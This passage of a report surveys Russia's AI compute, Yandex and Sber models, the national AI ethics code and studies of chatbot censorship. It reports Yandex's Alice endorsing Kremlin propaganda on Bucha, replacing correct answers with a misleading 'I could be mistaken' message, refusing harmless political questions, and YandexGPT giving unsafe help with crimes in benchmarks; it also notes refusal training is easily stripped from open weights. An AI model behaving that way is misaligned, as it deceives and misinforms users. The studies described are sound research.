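The price was about $270,000 a server, close to what Western customers were paying. Russian resellers presumably added their own margin, and the buyers got no dependable warranty or support. Still, these records aren't evidence that sanctions made chips unaffordable. Scale is the harder problem, because a thousand servers are easier to hide in ordinary trade than the tens of thousands in a frontier data centre, and a supplier may be cut off at any time.

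### How much computing power Russia has

Public figures for Russia's computing power are old and incomplete. The government's AI strategy puts the combined power of Russian supercomputers at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and sets a target of 1 exaflop by 2030. The 2022 figure matches the sum of Russia's seven entries on the Top500 list, and Yandex's three machines account for about two thirds of it. El Capitan, a single American supercomputer, reached 1.74 exaflops in November 2024.

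Those scores measure scientific calculations, and many AI clusters are not on the list. Epoch AI's count of known AI clusters is a better comparison. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of their total performance and China about 15%, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. By mid-2025 xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site.

Yandex no longer discloses what it uses. The developers of YaLM-100B named their 800 A100s, but the 2026 technical report on the Foundation model does not name the chips. Old ones would have been enough. Suppose Yandex had used its three 2021 supercomputers at 20% of their theoretical speed:

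3,776 × 312 trillion × 0.2 = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Foundation's final run took about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, or 16 days at that rate. Training a model of this size therefore doesn't require any chips imported after the invasion. The same machines would need about 67 years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

### People, cloud services and money

In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left and not returned. About 80% of them were still working for Russian companies, so the loss of skill was limited at first, but it would grow as people changed jobs. The war and that autumn's mobilisation caused much of the emigration, and sanctions played a smaller part. Volozh has said he helped about 1,000 Yandex employees relocate.

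Amazon and Microsoft stopped taking new Russian cloud customers in March 2022. Yandex and Sber could cope with this because they run their own clouds. The change probably hurt universities and small companies more, since they had rented foreign GPUs and now had to depend on the few Russian firms that owned any.

Yandex can't raise money on Western markets, and borrowing in Russia has been expensive. Russia's central bank held its main interest rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025. But Yandex has enough cash for modest purchases. Its revenue rose 16% to 386 billion roubles in the second quarter of 2026, and it spent 12.5 billion roubles buying back its own shares, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» в рамках buy back выкупил 3,3 млн акций* (2026). At 80 roubles to the dollar, the buyback money would have paid for about 580 servers at Shreya's price, with more accelerators than Yandex's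 three 2021 supercomputers combined.

### Can Russia compete?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in June 2025 that Russia could not compete at the frontier. A more favourable reading is that efficient designs, open Chinese models and domestic training keep Russia a capable follower. Three recent Russian models help to test both views: Foundation, Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, and T-pro 2.0 from T-Tech, T-Bank's technology arm.

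| Model | Starting point | Parameters (active) | Developer's own training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 32 billion (all) | About 8 × 10²¹ |
| Foundation | Random weights | 80 billion (3 billion) | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber's own pretraining | 432 billion (28 billion) | Perhaps 3 × 10²⁴ |

The GigaChat figure is based on the assumption that Sber used as many tokens as Yandex did for Foundation, 18.1 trillion. It could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then Grok 4 took roughly a hundred times as much training compute, so Clark is right on that measure by a wide margin.

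GigaChat is also the best evidence for the other reading. The United States, the EU and Britain fully sanctioned Sber in 2022 and left Yandex unsanctioned, yet Sber has built a much larger model than Yandex has. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a similar amount of computing in 2024 and put the cost of renting the chips at $5.6 million. Sber can afford that several times over, with enough left for failed runs and experiments.

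T-Tech avoided most of the training needed for T-pro by building it on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It trained the model on about 40 billion more tokens, roughly 0.1% of the number Alibaba had already used. T-pro is useful in Russian, but this approach depends on what Alibaba chooses to publish, and Alibaba kept the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, private in September 2025. Foundation is less exposed to such decisions, and it is competitive on Russian facts, though not on English ones.

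So "capable follower" fits, though much of the capability comes from China. Even the models Russian companies train themselves use published Chinese designs. Foundation uses Moonshot AI's attention method, and Sber used DeepSeek's architecture for the first GigaChat 3 models in November 2025.

### What counts as a sovereign model?

Vladimir Putin said at Sber's AI conference in November 2025 that Russia could not accept a critical dependence on foreign AI systems. Politicians and companies call a model that avoids such dependence "sovereign", but they disagree about how much of it has to be Russian.

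By the loosest definition, a model is sovereign if a Russian company holds the weights and runs them on computers in Russia. T-Tech's T-pro, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen, qualifies because Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that T-Tech has already downloaded. Holding the weights protects against the most immediate risk, a sudden loss of service, but it doesn't guarantee access to the next version. The developer also inherits any biases or hidden flaws from the original training.

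A stricter definition requires training from scratch. GigaChat and Foundation meet it, while T-pro and the Alice AI LLM of October 2025 do not. Sber would benefit from a rule that excludes adapted models, and T-Tech would lose. Yandex has had models of both kinds, and began to advertise the absence of foreign components when it released Foundation in September 2026.

If the definition also covers training data, Foundation may not qualify, because a model derived from Qwen helped select some of its texts. If it covers chips, probably no large Russian model qualifies. Any law or subsidy reserved for sovereign models has to use one of these definitions. Requiring training from scratch would push companies to repeat work that Alibaba has already given away, using chips that are hard to replace. But Russia would then still have engineers who know how to pretrain a model if the supply of open models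 ended.

### Sanctions or lack of capital?

Russia was behind in AI before the sanctions. Training Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 14 times as many as YaLM-100B, which Yandex trained on chips it had bought freely. Yandex's revenue in 2021 was about $4.8 billion, while Google's parent, Alphabet, spent more than five times that on buildings and equipment.

France gives a rough idea of what might have happened without sanctions. Mistral, its leading AI company, can buy any Nvidia chip and has raised billions of euros. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. The model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, which puts it in the same class as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, below the frontier. An unsanctioned Yandex would probably have built something similar, perhaps a year or two earlier and with less trouble. A cluster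 of 200,000 chips at Shreya's price would cost $6.8 billion, which at 80 roubles to the dollar is more than Yandex's revenue for a quarter.

Nebius complicates this comparison. It began with about 1,300 people, one substantial data centre and the proceeds of a forced sale. Two years later, it spends more on equipment each quarter than Yandex earns in revenue. Nebius doesn't train frontier models, and it raised the money during an extraordinary boom. But its deals with Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would have been impossible for a company in Russia, so the war and the sanctions also explain some of Yandex's apparent lack of capital.

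## What did Yandex promise in Russia's AI ethics code, and how do its models behave?

Yandex helped write Russia's national code of AI ethics. According to HSE University, a deputy prime minister said at the signing that Vladimir Putin had asked the country's AI developers in December 2020 for a code. TASS reported that the AI Alliance, an industry group, drafted it with the government's Analytical Center and the Economic Development Ministry. The alliance's members were Yandex, Sber, the telecoms company MTS, the social-media company VK, the oil company Gazprom Neft and a state investment fund. They signed the code in Moscow on 26 October 2021.

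Rostelecom and two technical universities, Skoltech and MIPT, were also among the first signatories, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021). The number of signatories reached 820 in September 2024, when a government centre announced 423 signings, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reports that another 33 organisations from 22 countries joined at a forum in 2025. The foreign signatories include two Ugandan universities and a company called Africa Leadership Awards, so these totals are a poor measure of how many developers of large models have joined.

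### What the signatories agreed to

The code covers only civilian AI, and only issues that Russian law does not already regulate. Its main principle is that human rights and freedoms are the highest value. The Russian text contains both duties and recommendations, and several of the clauses that matter most for chatbots are recommendations.

| Subject | What signatories agreed to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
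| Russian law | Know it and obey it at every stage of building and using AI | Must |
| Responsibility | Never leave moral choices to a machine; a person or company answers for all the consequences | Must |
| Human oversight | Supervise every system as its purpose requires, and let people overrule important decisions where "reasonably applicable" | Should |
| Disclosure | Tell people they are dealing with AI when human rights or critical areas of life are at stake, and let them stop | Recommended |
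| Risk | Assess the risks to people, society and the state throughout a system's life | Recommended |
| General or "strong" AI | Work together to identify ways of creating it and to prevent the threats it may pose | Recommended |

Under the disclosure clause, a company would not have to label a chatbot that people use for casual conversation. The clause on strong AI comes under a heading about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. It requires the use of strong AI to be under state control, but it doesn't set a threshold for when a system counts as strong or give developers a test to run. Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog complained about such vagueness in August 2022, asking what the criteria for "reasonably applicable" were, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*.

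### Voluntary rules and binding ones

Joining is voluntary. Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, preferably within two months. A commission considers applications and keeps a public register, and the AI Alliance runs its secretariat. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* lists Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, and Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank among the commission's members, so companies that wrote the code also help to oversee it.

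The code has no complaints procedure, penalties or rule for expelling a member, so it is unclear what the commission could do about a breach. The commission's announcements on the code's website concern new members and recommendations. The only incentive is that others may consider a company's membership and compliance when offering it support. This is a good reason to join, but it encourages compliance only if somebody checks, and certification is voluntary too.

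The argument for such a code is that it can be changed faster than a law. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, has argued that it is premature to write AI principles into law while the technology is changing so quickly. This was a reasonable view in October 2021, when ChatGPT was still a year away and a new law would probably have included little about chatbots.

Critics of self-regulation say that companies use it to avoid binding laws. Some evidence from Russia supports this. According to the AI centre at MGIMO, a Moscow university, developers wanted a human-centred approach without hard restrictions. The alliance tells businesses in its brochure that joining lets them put their position to the state through self-regulation. But the government commissioned the code and helped write it, so industry was hardly resisting the government. Both industry and government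 seem to have wanted light rules.

Russia has since added some binding rules with narrower aims. Since October 2023, websites that use recommendation algorithms have had to tell their users. In July 2024, Russia amended its law on experimental regimes, which lets companies test technologies such as driverless cars with some of the usual rules suspended. Companies testing AI this way must now insure against harm to people and property, and a commission investigates any harm that occurs. These rules were not written for chatbots on general release, so someone harmed by following Alice's medical advice would have to rely mainly on ordinary civil and consumer law.

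### Refusals about political figures

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested how 14 models describe 2,371 political figures. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the person's name, in up to six languages. The researchers counted a refusal as "hard censorship" and counted it as "soft censorship" when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as a crime or achievement.

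Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but YandexGPT 4 Lite and Sber's GigaChat had very high refusal rates in Russian. Both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Noels and colleagues suggest that the two companies tailored their moderation to a domestic audience. That fits most of the results, but Russian politics can't easily explain why YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, perhaps because its Spanish was weak.

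The evidence on omissions is less clear. YandexGPT left out more than most models, but so did Anthropic's Claude, and both wrote shorter answers than average. The panel that decided what a full answer should contain was also mostly Western.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from a filter, a separate program that checks the question or the answer and substitutes a prewritten message if it finds a forbidden topic. A refusal can also come from training, when developers fine-tune a model on examples of declining certain requests. The model then writes its own refusals, and the wording varies.

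Noels and colleagues separated the two kinds of refusal by counting identical replies. If a model answers many different questions with exactly the same sentence, that sentence probably comes from a filter. YandexGPT produced both kinds. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine. Some of the refusals in varied wording may be appropriate, because a model with no information about a minor politician should reply that it has none.

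There is more direct evidence of a filter in Alice. Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, asked it in English whether the massacre in Bucha was staged. Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in this town near Kyiv in early 2022, and the Kremlin claims that Ukraine faked the evidence. Alice began to answer correctly, but a refusal then replaced the answer on the screen. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a video of this. The model could evidently give the right answer, and a later step removed it.

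Bias can also enter through the training text without anyone at Yandex intending it. Most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, where the law suppresses alternatives to the state's view. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a European model filtered their Russian data for state propaganda for this reason. It also cites a network of pro-Russian sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into the training data of language models. Yandex, which trains on pages from its own search index, faces the same problem on a larger scale.

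### What Alice tells people about the war

In May 2024, Alice was avoiding Russian-language questions about the war in Ukraine. Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that it would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). He said ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Earlier that month, former president Dmitry Medvedev had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging other political questions, The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports. In February 2025, when Thomas Kent of Columbia University asked Alice whether Russia was a democracy, it replied that it did not understand the topic, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Alice,’ Russia’s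 AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*.

By January 2026, Alice was answering Russian speakers' questions about the war in Ukraine mostly with Kremlin narratives. Samokhodskyi put seven questions about the war to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 responses. In Russian, Alice refused none of the questions and endorsed Kremlin narratives in six of its seven answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged, according to Res Publica. In English, it refused six of the seven questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026) in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. DeepSeek used Kremlin terminology in two of its seven Russian answers, and the four Western chatbots never endorsed propaganda outright.

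Seven questions are too few for a reliable percentage, but the change on Bucha between 2024 and 2026 is striking. Pressure from officials could explain it, as could a newer model that draws on Russian websites for its answers. Samokhodskyi calls the overwritten English answer deliberate censorship, and somebody at Yandex must have built the filter. The study cannot show who wanted the filter or why, and its published method rules out any attempt to prove intent.

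Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) describes a more recent test, from 21 July 2026, of nine questions in English. Alice AI answered six fairly candidly, dating the war to Russia's attack in 2022 and calling it a war rather than a "special military operation". It declined to say who started the war, who was responsible for starting it and who was responsible for continuing it. The first refusal was in Russian, and when the testers asked for a reply in English, Alice AI answered "Russia".

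This looks like a filter that blocks questions about blame but can miss them if the wording changes slightly. Alice answered more openly in English than it had in January, but the questions were different and Yandex had updated the models in June. Russian speakers, who are most of Alice's users, may still be getting the answers Samokhodskyi recorded.

Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, also treats the war itself as a forbidden topic. *Generic visuality of war* (2025) found that it blocked 49% of prompts about the war, including some about "liberation" by Russia, while the American generator Midjourney blocked none. A company that only wanted to spread propaganda would have allowed the "liberation" prompts, so fear of trouble is a better explanation for the blocking.

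### The law, and Yandex's explanation

In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. That December a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for discussing the Bucha killings on YouTube. Prosecutions for speaking out have become everyday occurrences, according to Index on Censorship's *Russia* (2026). It is less clear how such laws apply to a chatbot's answers, but Yandex's managers have an obvious interest in avoiding prosecution. Russian law also requires search engines to hide sites that the authorities have blocked, so any answer that Alice bases on search results draws on censored results.

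Yandex's explanation to users is the message Alice displayed in the July test, which said "There are topics on which I could be mistaken", so it is best to remain silent. That would be sensible if the model were unreliable on these topics, but it is misleading when a filter has just deleted a correct answer. It also doesn't explain why Alice didn't stay silent about Bucha in Russian.

The ethics code does little to prevent any of this. Its section on truthfulness covers information about AI systems, such as their limits and risks, and does not require a chatbot's answers to be accurate. Signatories must also obey Russian law, so a refusal to discuss Bucha arguably complies with the code. Users would have a stronger complaint under its recommendation to inform them reliably about a system's limitations.

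### The safest model in Russian?

Safety tests can lump together refusing to discuss a war and refusing to help a fraudster, though the two are different. In *Qorǵau*, Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) put 4,383 questions in Russian and 3,786 in Kazakh to a total of twelve language models. Some questions were direct requests for something harmful, some disguised the request, and some were harmless but sounded dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human judges about 91% of the time on a sample in Russian.

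YandexGPT came first in Russian, with 93.6% safe answers against 93.5% for Claude. It came third in Kazakh, with 90.7%, and last in English, with 80.3%. The researchers broke down the Russian results by subject for six of the models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, with the five general areas weighted by their number of questions.

| Model | Malicious uses | All five general areas | Regional topics | Overall |
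|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.4 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 6.9 | 2.9 | 28.0 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.5 | 3.5 | 32.5 | 14.5 |
| Vikhr-Nemo | 12.7 | 5.6 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 6.8 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| YandexGPT | 17.0 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 6.4 |

YandexGPT ranked first only because of its results on regional topics, which make up 38% of the Russian questions and include politics, disputed history and human rights in Russia and Kazakhstan. In the general areas, it had the worst record of the six models. When asked for help with crimes, unethical acts or disinformation campaigns (the "malicious uses" area), it gave unsafe answers about one time in six, twelve times Claude's rate.

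The scoring also favours models that refuse often, because Goloburda and colleagues counted every refusal as safe, even when the question was harmless. YandexGPT often replied "I don't know" or told users to look on the internet, in Russian even when the question was in Kazakh. The researchers suspect a filter outside the model, which would explain why the scores fall in other languages. If they are right, Yandex had built stronger protection against political embarrassment than against crime. The test predates the current Alice AI, and Yandex may have improved its safeguards since.

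### Catastrophic risks and the open Foundation model

Neither the political tests nor *Qorǵau* measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks defining when such risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. A Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed, but no Russian company did. Yandex's closest commitment is the ethics code, with its recommendations to assess risks and cooperate on strong AI.

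Many developers release a new model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Yandex's technical report on Foundation is more like a research paper and contains no safety evaluation.

The omission probably matters little for this model. Foundation's training compute was about one thirtieth of the level at which the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, and people who want to misuse an open model have stronger ones to choose from. Testing whether Foundation refuses harmful requests would also mean little, since it is only a base model. Even with a chat model, anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its refusal training.

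A test of dangerous knowledge and skills would be more useful. Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, and the skills Foundation uses to repair software overlap with those needed to find security flaws. Yandex could have asked Foundation and a comparable Qwen model the same questions about biology and hacking, then published the difference in their results. This would have cost very little compared with training, and Yandex cannot recall the weights if it later finds a problem.

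The case for testing Yandex's planned reasoning model will be stronger, because a model that acts for users could make mistakes that cost them money or expose their data, even if it is far less capable than the leading models.
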